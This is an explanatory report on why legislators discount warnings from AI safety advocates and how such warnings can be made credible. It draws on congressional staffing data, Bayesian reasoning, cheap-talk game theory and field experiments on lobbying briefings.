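# How AI safety advocates can make their claims credible to sceptical legislators

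## How legislators get information and why they discount it

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either through misuse or because a capable system does things its makers did not intend and cannot stop. As part of that effort, researchers, non-profits, current and former employees of AI companies, and sometimes the companies themselves warn legislators of a danger and ask for a policy response. In this report, "advocate" means any of them, whatever their motives.

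Legislators can rarely check advocates' warnings about AI themselves. They also know that advocates want something from them, so they often discount a claim, giving it less weight than it would deserve from a neutral, informed source. Whether this is a mistake or reasonable caution depends on where legislators get their information, how much of it they can examine, and how strong a warning from an interested party is as evidence.

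### Who informs a legislator

Members of the US Congress seldom deal with technical questions directly. Their personal staff read the mail, take the meetings and write recommendations, while committee staff work on bills and line up witnesses for hearings. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, lists the other sources of information on science and technology. Two are support agencies within Congress, the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The rest are executive agencies, universities, think tanks, non-profits, lobbyists and the National Academies. Members also hear from constituents, and colleagues and party leaders give them their views on bills.

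Legislators get two kinds of information. Policy information is about a problem or what a bill would do, such as whether a chatbot can help someone make a weapon and whether a testing rule would detect that. Political information is about what voters, colleagues or organised groups want. A university scientist may have plenty of policy information but no political information, while a trade union is often in the opposite position.

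Offices have little time to sort through either. Kornberg and Whitehead (2026) note in *Eight Solutions to Unstick Congress* that House rules have limited each member to 18 permanent staff since 1975, and that a budget of about $1.5 million does not pay competitive salaries for even that many. Committee staff shrank by 35% in the House and 15% in the Senate between 1997 and 2015. Neither chamber has a committee devoted to technology. Goldschmidt (2024) reports in *State of the Congress 2024* that 81% of senior staff surveyed by the Congressional Management Foundation in late 2023 felt overwhelmed by their jobs, and only 54% were satisfied with the knowledge and skills of staff. Only 138 of some 2,700 people answered, so the exact figures are unreliable. However, the share "very satisfied" with access to nonpartisan expertise inside Congress had risen by 20 points in a year.

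Congress is short of expertise on AI. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says congressional staff keep telling him "my boss wants to do something on AI" but have no further direction. Companies fill the gap with briefings. Transformer puts 2025 lobbying spending across all subjects at $26 million for Meta, $16.5 million for Google and $6 million for Anthropic and OpenAI together. Some offices bring in expertise through fellowships. The computer scientist Serena Booth advised the Democratic side of the Senate Banking Committee this way, and an adviser like her can correct advocates as well as companies. In *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, she calls the idea that AI is unregulated a misconception, because older laws on lending and consumer protection already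 bind the firms that use it.

Legislators and their staff now also get information from AI. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), six in ten policymakers use AI at least once a day, most often for background research. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes a congressional subcommittee that used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the members' questions. Staff complained to the Post that chatbots invented bills and wrote clumsy prose, but not that their answers favoured the companies that made them. Still, an office that uses a chatbot to check a warning about AI companies is consulting a product of those companies.

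*Informational Lobbying* (Lerner, 2020) reviews a long line of research showing that lobbyists spend much of their effort on legislators who already agree with them. One explanation is that lobbying acts as a subsidy, giving friendly but overworked offices free research, drafting and contacts. If AI advocates behave the same way, sceptical legislators get the least help from them and know them least well.

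Germany, by contrast, kept its parliamentary office for technology assessment. Transformer notes that the office published a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's launch. In parliamentary systems such as the United Kingdom's, civil servants develop more of the policy, so advocates there have to convince expert officials as well as politicians.

### What hearings and staff surveys show

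Committee hearings are the part of this exchange that leaves a public record. *How Are Politicians Informed*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 and classifies their 755,540 witnesses by organisation. Federal officials made up 25%, corporations 8.9%, think tanks and universities together 8.5%, and non-profits 7.5%. For House hearings from 1997 on, the paper also counts words that tend to go with "analytical" information, meaning checkable statements about policy. Officials and researchers used the highest share of such words, and private citizens and religious groups the lowest. The gap is modest, about 32 extra words in an average testimony of some 1,900, and word counts are a better measure of how witnesses speak than of whether their claims are true.

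The more useful finding for advocates is that House committees drew more of their witnesses from agencies, universities, think tanks and corporations when a hearing had no bill attached. When the hearing was about a specific bill, the balance shifted towards unions, trade associations and membership groups, which can tell members who will be pleased and who will be angry. Ban and colleagues read this as a switch from policy information to political information. *How Congress Gathers Information* (Ban, Park and You, 2025) explains that members are more open to diverse views when they have no firm position to defend.

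Party interest also affects whom committees call to testify. When the president's party did not control the House, officials' share of witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points, and committees called more researchers and more people from within Congress. Even the best-informed witnesses are therefore called less often when the majority distrusts the people they work for.

A legislature that loses expertise of its own may also call in less from outside. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress on science from 1972 until a new Republican majority closed it in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on the OTA most with the rest, and found that the share of research witnesses at those two dropped by at least 24%. Two committees are a small sample, and the same majority was cutting committee staff at the time. But Ban and colleagues sensibly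 suggest that it takes some expertise to know which expert to call.

None of this shows whether members believed what they heard. The committee chair decides most of the witness list, and some members use hearings to grandstand. *Scientists in Congress*, by Ban, Park and You, uses transcripts from 1997 to 2018 and finds that members of both parties grandstand more when they question research witnesses, especially when the witness is from a think tank or the issue is polarised. That makes a hearing an unpromising setting for a think-tank researcher to warn about AI.

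The best evidence on what happens inside an office comes from *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018). In August 2016 it surveyed chiefs of staff, legislative directors and their equivalents, and got answers from 101 people in 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. Staff estimated what share of their member's constituents supported each of five policies, and the paper compared their guesses with opinion estimates for that district or state. On background checks for gun sales, 91% of staff underestimated public support, and on limits to carbon emissions, 78% did. Staff also tended to assume that constituents shared their own opinions, and those with long experience or a close election were not noticeably more accurate. The survey did not ask about AI, but if offices misread the public on issues this familiar, advocates should not assume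 that offices know what voters think of AI.

Two experiments in the survey bear more directly on how offices weigh a source, and one of them dealt with campaign donors. Half the staff saw a list of four kinds of people and reported how many, but not which, had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had contributed to their member's campaign. The first half averaged 2.84 and the second 3.30, which implies that about 45% of staff had gained a new perspective from a donor. But the standard error was 27 points, so the true share could be almost anything from zero to nearly everyone (p = 0.098). The question also can't show whether the contribution itself influenced staff, since a donor can also have a good argument.

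In the other experiment, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked staff to imagine that their office had received letters about a bill, and randomly varied who had written them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62% of staff judged the letters very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% for ordinary constituents and 29% for members of a non-profit citizens' group. More than a third thought the letters from the citizens' group were "not at all representative". The researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance, and each group of staff had only 17 to 36 people, but the gap between employees and the other writers is large.

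The letters differed only in their source, yet staff discounted those from members of a citizens' group and not those from employees of a single firm. This is hard to defend fully, since both groups are unrepresentative. But the letters carried political information, and staff who doubt that a group speaks for the district may still believe what it tells them about a technology.

### What a warning is worth

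Bayesian updating, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief on new evidence, makes it possible to say how much discounting is reasonable. It starts from a prior, the probability a legislator gives to a claim before hearing the message, and ends with a posterior, the probability afterwards. What takes one to the other is the likelihood ratio: how probable the message is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule works on odds:

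posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a legislator gives some AI danger a 10% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9. An advocate then raises the alarm. The legislator thinks this advocate would do so 90% of the time if the danger were real, and 60% of the time if it were not, because the advocate worries easily or has an organisation to fund. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so the odds move to 1.5 to 9 and the legislator's estimate rises to about 14%.

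Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such dangers, 100 are real, and the advocate warns about 90 of them. The advocate also warns about 540 of the 900 that are not real. That makes 630 warnings, of which 90, or one in seven, are right.

A neutral expert who gives the same warning might also speak up 90% of the time about a real danger, but only 10% of the time about an unreal one. The ratio is then 9, and the legislator's posterior is 50%. The discount is the gap between this and the 14% the legislator reaches after hearing the advocate. It arises even though nobody has lied and the legislator has not been stubborn. Its size depends on the 60%, the legislator's estimate of how often this advocate would sound the alarm over nothing. If that estimate is right, 14% is the correct belief, but if the advocate is actually as careful as the expert, the legislator is badly underrating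 the danger.

The example also shows why more eloquence does so little. A more frightening speech leaves the ratio at 1.5 if the advocate would have given the same speech whether or not the danger was real. The legislator would have learned more from silence. This advocate stays quiet about only 10 of the 100 real dangers but 360 of the 900 unreal ones, so a year without a warning would lower the legislator's estimate of the chance that the danger is real from 10% to under 3%.

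### Three things that look like discounting

A legislator might hear an advocate's warning and commit to nothing for at least three reasons other than disbelief. Advocates may mistake any of these for disbelief, but each calls for a different response.

Inattention is probably the most common reason a message fails to change a legislator's view, because the message never registers. Crowded agendas have a similar effect even on members who know the issue. In September 2026, after dire warnings from the AI industry, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Senator John Barrasso, the Republican whip, saw no bill ready for a vote and pointed to a tight timetable and other priorities. Several senators said that their party's policy lunch that day had not covered AI regulation in depth.

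A legislator may also accept the facts but weigh them differently. Suppose a bill would prevent 100 units of harm if the danger is real, and two legislators both put the probability of that at 14%. The expected benefit is 14 units. If one of them thinks the bill would do 10 units of harm, she votes for it. If the other puts that harm at 20 units, because he fears that China will pull ahead, he votes against it, and would do so at any probability below 20%. Speaker Mike Johnson's reaction that September combined this kind of objection with disbelief. He called the industry's talk of AI wiping out humanity overstated, and said that a moratorium would lose the United States its edge over China. An advocate would have to answer both objections.

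Motivated rejection means rejecting a claim because its consequences are unwelcome. President Trump, who opposes new restrictions on American AI companies, called the issue a "hoax". That remark is equally consistent with motivated rejection and ordinary disbelief, and as a public statement it may reflect neither. Senator Thom Tillis, also a Republican, objected to the word but still wanted industry to take the lead on regulation, so doubts about the danger and doubts about new rules do not always go together.

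What would tell these apart is a change in one thing at a time:

- If the legislator cannot recall the claim a week later, the trouble is inattention, and a better argument would have fared no better.
- If belief rises when a more neutral person gives the same evidence, the legislator was discounting the source.
- If the legislator states a probability close to the advocate's and still opposes the bill, but would support a cheaper one, they disagree about values or costs.
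- If belief in the danger itself rises when the proposed remedy becomes more congenial, with source and evidence unchanged, rejection was motivated.

The last test is the hardest to run cleanly, because an advocate who proposes a different remedy may also seem like a different sort of person. A legislator who trusts the advocate more for that reason is responding reasonably to evidence. Researchers can avoid this problem in experiments by assigning the remedy at random and telling participants so. Nobody can do that in an ordinary meeting, which is a reason to be slow to accuse a legislator of motivated reasoning.

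Some legislators already worry about the dangers of AI. At a House roundtable in April 2026, members of both parties raised fears of their own, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account from the Office of Rep. Dave Min. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, a think-tank founder, answered that he did not think AI would kill us, then asked for serious federal money for safety research.

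Where lawmakers do mark AI warnings down, their reasons are mostly these:

- The speaker stands to gain, as when critics accuse AI companies of warning for profit.
- The claims are hype, inflated by people who need attention for a product or a cause.
- Earlier predictions of disaster did not come true.
- The worst harms have not happened, so there is nothing to show a constituent.
- The warning comes from people the lawmaker associates with the other party.

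In the example, the absence of visible harm mainly lowers the legislator's prior. The other four give him reason to think the advocate would have raised the alarm anyway, which pushes the 60% up. If it reaches 90%, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the meeting doesn't change what he believes.

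## Cheap talk and what a bare claim can convey

A legislator who discounts a warning is guessing how often the advocate would have given it even if there were no danger. Economists can derive that number by starting from what the advocate wants and working out what she would say in each situation. They then work out what the legislator should believe when he hears her warning.

Their analysis applies to cheap talk, meaning a message that takes no money or effort to send, that nobody can check and that binds no one. Much of what advocates say in meetings is cheap talk. For example, "This technology could cause a catastrophe within five years" qualifies if the speaker brings no test results and loses nothing by being wrong.

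### Why full honesty unravels

Most later work starts from a model by Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Applied to an AI law, it has three steps:

1. The advocate learns how severe a risk is, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (catastrophic). The legislator knows only that every value is equally likely.
2. The advocate sends the legislator a message.
3. The legislator chooses how strict a law to pass, also on a scale from 0 to 1.

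The legislator wants the strictness of the law to match the severity of the risk. The advocate wants it stricter than that by an amount b, her bias. Each suffers a loss equal to the square of the gap between the law and the one they wanted, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1. Both know all of this, including the size of b. The bias could come from greed, but an advocate who gives future generations more weight than the legislator does would also want a stricter law on the same facts.

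Suppose the advocate's bias, b, is 0.1 and the legislator at first takes every report at face value. An advocate who sees a severity of 0.4 wants a law of 0.5, so she reports 0.5. The legislator knows her bias, so he starts subtracting 0.1. She then reports 0.6 to get the law she wants, and he has to subtract 0.2. He can't rely on precise reports, because whatever he subtracts, she gains by adding a little more.

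This hurts the advocate too. If she could bind herself to tell the truth, the legislator would lose nothing and she would lose only 0.01, the square of her bias. Otherwise, her smallest expected loss from cheap talk is about 0.04.

### How much gets through

Vaguer messages do better. Suppose the advocate says only "mild" or "serious", and the legislator takes "mild" to mean a severity below 0.3 and "serious" to mean one above it. His best response is to set the law at the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "mild" and 0.65 for "serious".

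The advocate now has no reason to lie. At a severity of 0.2 she would like a law of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she says "mild". At 0.4 she would like 0.5, so she says "serious". At exactly 0.3 she would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two laws, so she doesn't mind which she gets. She stays honest because the messages are vague. She can exaggerate a mild risk only by saying "serious", which would raise the law by 0.5, far more than she wants.

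Game theorists call this an equilibrium, meaning that neither person can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium the advocate in effect reports only which interval the severity falls in. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem stands.

The dividing line has to be at 0.3. If it were at 0.5, the two laws would be 0.25 and 0.75, and an advocate who saw a severity of 0.45 would want 0.55 and say "serious". The line only holds where she is indifferent between the two laws, and that requires each interval to be longer than the one below it by 4b. With N intervals, these extra lengths add up to 2N(N − 1)b. They have to fit on a scale of length 1 with some room to spare, so N messages are possible only if

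2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.1, two messages take up 0.4 of the scale and fit, while three would need 1.2. The same rule gives the results for other biases:

| Bias b | Messages | Dividing lines | Laws passed | Legislator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.15, 0.65 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.05, 0.55 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.50 | 0.083 |

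A legislator who learns nothing sets the law at 0.5 and has an expected loss of 0.083. An advocate with a bias of 0.1 cuts that loss to 0.031, and the legislator's typical error falls from 0.29 to 0.18. A biased advocate can therefore be well worth listening to even without proof. An advocate with a bias of 0.25 or more conveys nothing, however much she knows.

The alarming message is the vaguer one. With a bias of 0.1, "mild" narrows the severity to a range of 0.3, but "serious" leaves a range of 0.7. If the true severity is 0.95, the advocate gets a law of 0.65 and cannot convey that the risk is worse than that, because she would use any stronger word at 0.5 as well. At a true severity of 0.35 she also gets 0.65, which is stricter than even she wanted. With a bias of 0.2, "serious" covers nine tenths of the scale and moves the law only from 0.50 to 0.55. But if the same advocate says that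 a risk is mild, the legislator can be nearly certain that it is. For a lobbyist who wants a laxer law, the reassuring message is the vaguer one.

These figures assume that the advocate and the legislator reach the most informative equilibrium available. An uninformative equilibrium, which theorists call "babbling", also exists at every level of bias. In it, the legislator ignores whatever the advocate says, so she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and because she doesn't, he is right to ignore them. With a bias of 0.1, both would be better off using the two messages, which is a reason to expect that they will, but not a guarantee. Legislators who have decided that AI warnings are uninformative, and advocates who have stopped choosing their words carefully because nobody listens, could be stuck in the babbling equilibrium even though everyone is behaving rationally.

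### When the choice is yes or no

Legislators often have to vote on a bill as it stands, and cheap talk can then fail completely. If an advocate would say "pass it" whatever she knew, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the legislator learns nothing from her advice. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that always wants the highest possible bond rating, so nothing it says about its finances can be credible to the rating agency without some backing.

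An advocate who would sometimes say no is much better placed to persuade. Suppose the legislator thinks a bill is worth passing if severity is above 0.6, and that its net benefit rises linearly with severity. Knowing nothing, he expects a severity of 0.5 and votes against. If an advocate who would want the bill at any severity above 0.4 tells him to pass it, he can infer that severity is between 0.4 and 1, or 0.7 on average, so he votes in favour. If she would have wanted the bill at any severity above 0.1, the average would be only 0.55, and he would still vote against.

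The legislator should follow this advocate's advice only if the advocate would have declined to support the bill in more than the mildest fifth of cases, a threshold of 0.2. She can want the law more than he does and still persuade him, but he has to know that there are bills she wouldn't support. An AI safety group that has backed every proposed restriction gives him no reason to think there are any.

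### When the expert is a committee

The informed party can also be a group of legislators. In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) put a committee in the advocate's place and the full chamber in the listener's to explain why the House of Representatives often agrees to limit its own power to amend a committee's bill. Under an "open rule" members can change the bill as they like, and under a "closed rule" they must accept it unchanged or keep the status quo.

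They answer that the open rule wastes expertise. The chamber knows that the committee has its own preferences, so it can draw only rough conclusions from the bill. The committee expects the chamber to rewrite its work, so it has little reason to study the subject. A closed rule gives the committee more of the policy it wants, and in return the chamber gets a better-informed bill. The chamber benefits as long as the committee's preferences are not too far from its own and expertise is not too hard to acquire.

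The earlier example shows why a chamber might accept such a bargain. If the legislator let an expert with a bias of 0.1 write the law, it would be 0.1 too strict every time and his loss would be 0.01. If he listened to her and then decided for himself, his loss would be 0.031. Under a closed rule the chamber gives up less than the full decision, since it can still reject the bill.

The evidence for this theory is mixed. *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012) finds in House voting records that bills from sponsors with more extreme views were less likely to get a closed rule, as expected if the chamber gives up its power to amend only to people it mostly agrees with. But in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017) had students in Hong Kong play a game based on the theory, with two committee members who had opposing biases.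 The committee members did not convey significantly more information under the closed rule than under the open rule, and the students who played the chamber did better under the open rule.

An AI safety advocate often has to go through a committee to reach the floor, so she may have to convince people who have a bias of their own. *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries* models a legislature that must get its information from a strategic lobbyist, and finds that, even so, appointing a biased committee to deal with the lobbyist can be the legislature's best choice. Gilligan and Krehbiel's point about wasted expertise also applies to advocates. If a legislator will only ever hear "mild" or "serious", an advocacy group has little reason to pay for research that distinguishes a severity of 0.7 from 0.9.

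### When donors are listening too

Advocates rarely speak only to legislators. Donors read the same reports and watch the same hearings, so an advocate who depends on them has to consider how they will interpret what she says. Farrell and Gibbons asked how a second audience changes what a speaker can credibly say.

In their model the danger is either severe or mild, and only the speaker knows which. Her gain from an audience is how much better off she is if it acts on the truth than if it acts on the opposite claim. If that gain is positive whether the danger is severe or mild, she has no reason to lie and the audience can believe her. When she speaks in public, both audiences hear the same claim, so her incentive to tell the truth depends on the sum of her gains from the two.

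Take an advocate who always wants legislators to act. If the danger is severe, she gains 4 when they believe the truth, and if it is mild, the truth costs her 2. Legislators who hear her in private therefore can't rely on her. What happens in public depends on who else is listening:

| Other audience | Gain from truth if severe | Gain from truth if mild | Sum with legislators | Where she is credible |
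|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors who give more when alarmed | +3 | −3 | +7, −5 | Nowhere |
| Donors whose money she wants spent on real dangers | +1 | +3 | +5, +1 | In public, and to donors in private |
| The same donors, when she cares less about how they spend it | +1 | +1 | +5, −1 | Only to donors in private |
| Investors who avoid dangerous products | −2 | +4 | +2, +2 | Only in public |

Donors who reward alarm add to an advocate's temptation to exaggerate. She wants to be honest with other donors, and if that wish is strong enough, it also keeps her honest with legislators when both are listening. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline. If the wish is weaker, she would tell those donors in private that a danger had turned out to be mild, but not if legislators could overhear. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and compare it to a letter of recommendation that becomes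 less honest when its subject will read it.

A company might want legislators to think a technology is dangerous, perhaps to burden its competitors with rules, but want investors to think the same technology is safe. Neither audience could trust what the company said in private, but a public statement has to tell both the same thing, so the two temptations offset each other. The company may prefer to avoid making such a statement. If an AI company warns senators privately and won't repeat the warning to its shareholders, the senators have good reason to discount it.

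The sizes of these gains are invented, and a legislator could only estimate the real ones. But he can find out who funds an advocacy group and whether those funders would want to hear that a danger is smaller than they feared. In laboratory experiments, Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* found clear evidence that adding a second audience changed the communication between a speaker and the first.

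### Where the assumptions are weakest

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the legislator knows exactly how biased the advocate is, but a real legislator has to guess. An advocate with a bias of 0.05 could convey three levels of severity, but if the legislator thinks her bias is 0.25, he will ignore her, and his expected loss will be 0.083 instead of 0.016. She can't correct this by telling him that her bias is small, since every advocate would say that. A record of past dealings is valuable when a legislator is unsure whether an adviser is honest.

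In an experiment reported in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), speakers had private preferences, and they exaggerated more over time until communication broke down. The hidden preferences may not have been the only cause, because two speakers were competing for the listener's attention.

The model also assumes that lying carries no penalty as long as nobody can check the claim. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, points out that people usually communicate through several channels at once, and that misreporting does carry a penalty in some of them. An advocate who exaggerates in a meeting may have to write something more careful in a technical report.

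The restriction to a single issue matters more for advocates, because dropping it gives them something credible to say. Suppose there are two unrelated dangers, say AI-assisted bioweapons and AI-generated fraud, and the advocate wants the law on each to be stricter than the legislator does, by the same amount for both. She tells him which danger is worse. He then sets the law at 0.67 for the danger she names and 0.33 for the other. She has no reason to misreport the order, because her bias is the same on both issues and so doesn't favour either.

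Ranking the two dangers works however large the advocate's bias is. An advocate with a bias of 0.4 could tell the legislator nothing about either danger alone, yet her ranking would cut his expected loss over the two from 0.167 to 0.111. But this depends on her bias being the same for both dangers. If her group works only on bioweapons, he should expect her to rank bioweapons first whatever the facts are.

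### What people do in the laboratory

The model also assumes that the legislator and the advocate calculate perfectly. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tested whether people behave like that. The subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, played for money and never met the same partner twice. A sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9 and earned more the closer it was to the secret one. The sender earned more the closer the receiver's choice was to the secret number plus a set amount, which served as the bias.

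In the results below, a correlation of 1 means that messages matched the truth perfectly, or that receivers followed the messages perfectly, and 0 means no relation.

| Bias | Truth and message: predicted | Truth and message: actual | Message and choice: predicted | Message and choice: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
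| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

As predicted, communication got worse as the bias grew. But except at the smallest bias, where the model predicts complete honesty, senders were more truthful and receivers more trusting than the model predicts. The pattern did not fade over 31 rounds. Some senders always told the truth and some receivers always believed what they heard, while others lied or corrected for lies. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects.

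At the largest bias, the extra trust hurt the receivers. They earned about 66 points a round, but could have expected about 72 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. The senders gained roughly what the receivers lost. The messages still contained useful information, though. When a sender said "5", the true number was 1 in 44% of cases and 3.25 on average. Receivers who answered such a message with 3 would have earned about 80 points, against 70 for those who took it at face value. The receivers did badly because they discounted the messages too little.

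Battaglini and colleagues ran the one-speaker game on a finer scale, with a bias equivalent to the 0.1 in the worked example. The listeners' average loss was about 0.013, less than half the 0.031 the model predicts. When the experimenters doubled the bias, the loss rose to 0.038, compared with a predicted 0.061.

It is hard to say how much of this carries over to legislators. The finding that a larger bias leaves less room for communication has held up in several countries and versions of the game, and it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to students. The amount of surplus honesty is less certain to carry over, because students in these games deal with strangers for small sums, whereas lobbyists have careers to think about and legislators have heard many pitches.

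In *Professionals and students in a lobbying experiment*, Potters and van Winden (2000) recruited 30 public affairs professionals for a game in which the lobbyist always wanted the same decision and had to pay a small fee to send a message. The professionals behaved more as theory predicts than the students did, and they earned more. However, their messages also distinguished more sharply between the two possible situations, so experience does not simply make people less informative. Potters and van Winden think professional codes of conduct, which tell lobbyists never to misinform, may partly explain this. The professionals' experience was in sending messages, so the results are little evidence of how a practised legislator would judge them.

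Experimenters also tell the listener how biased the speaker is, while a legislator has to estimate it, and this difference probably matters more. In the Hong Kong experiment, speakers were more honest than the model predicted, which reduced listeners' losses by about 0.017. A legislator who mistakes a bias of 0.1 for one of 0.25 and stops listening loses about 0.052, even if the advocate is no more honest than the model predicts.

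## The same facts from different messengers

An advocate can't persuade a legislator that he overestimates her bias, but someone with no stake in the issue can give him the same facts. Researchers have tested whether this works with sitting legislators and real bills, though none concerned AI.

### One briefing, two messengers

The most direct test is *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), which reports four field experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. The researchers worked with three lobbyists: a citizen advocate, the in-house lobbyist of a private college, and the president of a trade association for colleges. The lobbyists did their ordinary work, except that the researchers randomly chose which legislators got information about which bills. The experiments produced over 2,000 observations, each one legislator's public position on one proposal.

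Only the first experiment varied the messenger while keeping the facts the same. It involved 81 members of a Southern state's lower house and 16 bills to help veterans, all of which had some cost or drawback. One messenger was a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature and now interviewed its members on public access television. The other was a staffer for the legislature's bipartisan Veterans Caucus. Camp and colleagues randomly assigned 24 legislators to the advocate, 29 to the staffer and the rest to neither, then drew four of the 16 bills for each briefing. Both men met legislators privately in their offices and gave the same policy information. The researchers measured whether the legislator cosponsored the bill, which means signing on publicly as a supporter.

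| Messenger | Observations | Cosponsored | Adjusted effect, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,084 | 16.3% | – | – |
| Citizen advocate | 96 | 13.5% | −1.2 | 2.1 |
| Legislative staffer | 116 | 26.7% | +4.0 | 3.1 |

Legislators briefed by the staffer cosponsored at a rate 10 points above that for bills on which nobody briefed them, but much of the gap arose because chance had given him more than his share of two bills that were popular anyway. Suppose that 60% of legislators would cosponsor each of those two without any briefing, and 10% would cosponsor each of the other 14. The overall rate is then about 16%. If the two popular bills make up a quarter of the staffer's briefings instead of an eighth, the legislators he briefs will cosponsor 22.5% of the time even if he has no effect. These invented figures show how chance can produce most of a 10-point gap. Camp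 and colleagues corrected for this by comparing briefed and unbriefed legislators on the same bill, which reduced the staffer's estimated effect to 4 points.

With a standard error of 3.1, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 10. The difference between the two messengers is also uncertain, at 5.2 points with a standard error of roughly 3.7 if the two estimates are close to independent. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists and that staffers may have an advantage in credibility. The difference is in that direction, but this experiment can't establish it. The experiment also had only one advocate and one staffer, so even a clear difference might have come from the two men's personalities.

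The other three experiments took place in a Northern state and concerned higher education funding. Legislators there don't cosponsor individual budget items, so Camp and colleagues counted tweets. In 2016 and again in 2017, the college lobbyist asked nearly every legislator to tweet in support of two programmes, and sent each legislator a one-page research report on one of the two. In 2016 legislators tweeted support for a programme in 1.4% of cases where they had been sent the report on it and 2.9% of cases where they had not, a difference of three tweets. In 2017 the figures were 2.4% and 3.4%, a difference of two tweets. In 2018 the trade association's president emailed about half the legislators, and nobody in either half tweeted.

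Tweets are a poor measure of persuasion. Legislators hardly ever tweeted about these programmes, so an argument could have changed many minds without showing up in their tweets. Some may never have seen the emails, although a few replies show that others did. The 2018 result, zero in both groups, provides almost no evidence either way. The 2016 and 2017 results are more useful because they make a gain of more than 2 or 3 points in legislators' public support unlikely. They don't rule out private persuasion, or influence at an earlier stage, since all four experiments began after the contents of the proposals were largely settled.

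### A better case for staff

Better evidence that a staffer's briefing works comes from the same Southern chamber a year earlier. In his doctoral dissertation, *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) reports briefing 76 legislators as the Veterans Caucus's intern, again on four bills each, drawn at random from 16. They cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. After he adjusted for differences between bills and between legislators, the gap was 5.0 points (standard error 1.7). Combining the two years for legislators who shared an office suite, he estimated that a staff briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 points (standard error 1.9). So the briefings probably raised support, even though the second year is inconclusive by itself.

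Camp and colleagues write that the staffer in their experiment was the same one as in the previous year. If so, the trusted insider in both years was a graduate student from Columbia University and one of the paper's authors. He had not worked in the building for long, but he could use the caucus's name, and he told legislators that the caucus had endorsed none of the bills. The advocate was a veteran who campaigned for veterans, so legislators could have guessed that he would favour almost any bill that helped veterans. If they did, his support for a bill told them little about it.

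One of the bills in Zelizer's first year contained a drafting error, and he said so in his briefings. Among legislators he had not briefed on the bill, 78% cosponsored it and 93% voted for it, and both figures were about 16 points lower among those he had briefed. The sponsor had fixed the error by the time of the vote, so the briefed legislators were apparently holding back over a problem that no longer existed. Zelizer warns against reading much into a single bill that he picked out afterwards. Still, the result suggests that legislators were not just responding to a friendly nudge to sign things, and that a staffer can hurt a proposal as well as help it.

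More discouragingly for anyone hoping to convert sceptics, Zelizer found that a briefing made little difference to legislators who had rarely cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. Among legislators who had done so at an average rate, a briefing raised cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7%, and the effect was larger still among those who had done so often. The messenger was the same throughout, so a trusted source didn't remove the influence of what legislators already thought of a bill's sponsor.

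The briefings also influenced legislators who had not attended them. Most legislators shared an office suite with one or two colleagues, and having an officemate briefed on a bill raised a legislator's own cosponsorship by 3.5 points, nearly as much as a direct briefing. When both had been briefed, support rose by 11.8 points. The effect of an officemate's briefing appeared only for bills that reached the floor, where it was 8.6 points, compared with 0.3 for bills that died in committee. Zelizer infers that legislators turn to a colleague for guidance only when they have to decide. Legislators chose their officemates, who were often friends, and nobody in the study shared an office with a member of the other party, so the experiment shows information spreading among people who already agree on a good deal.

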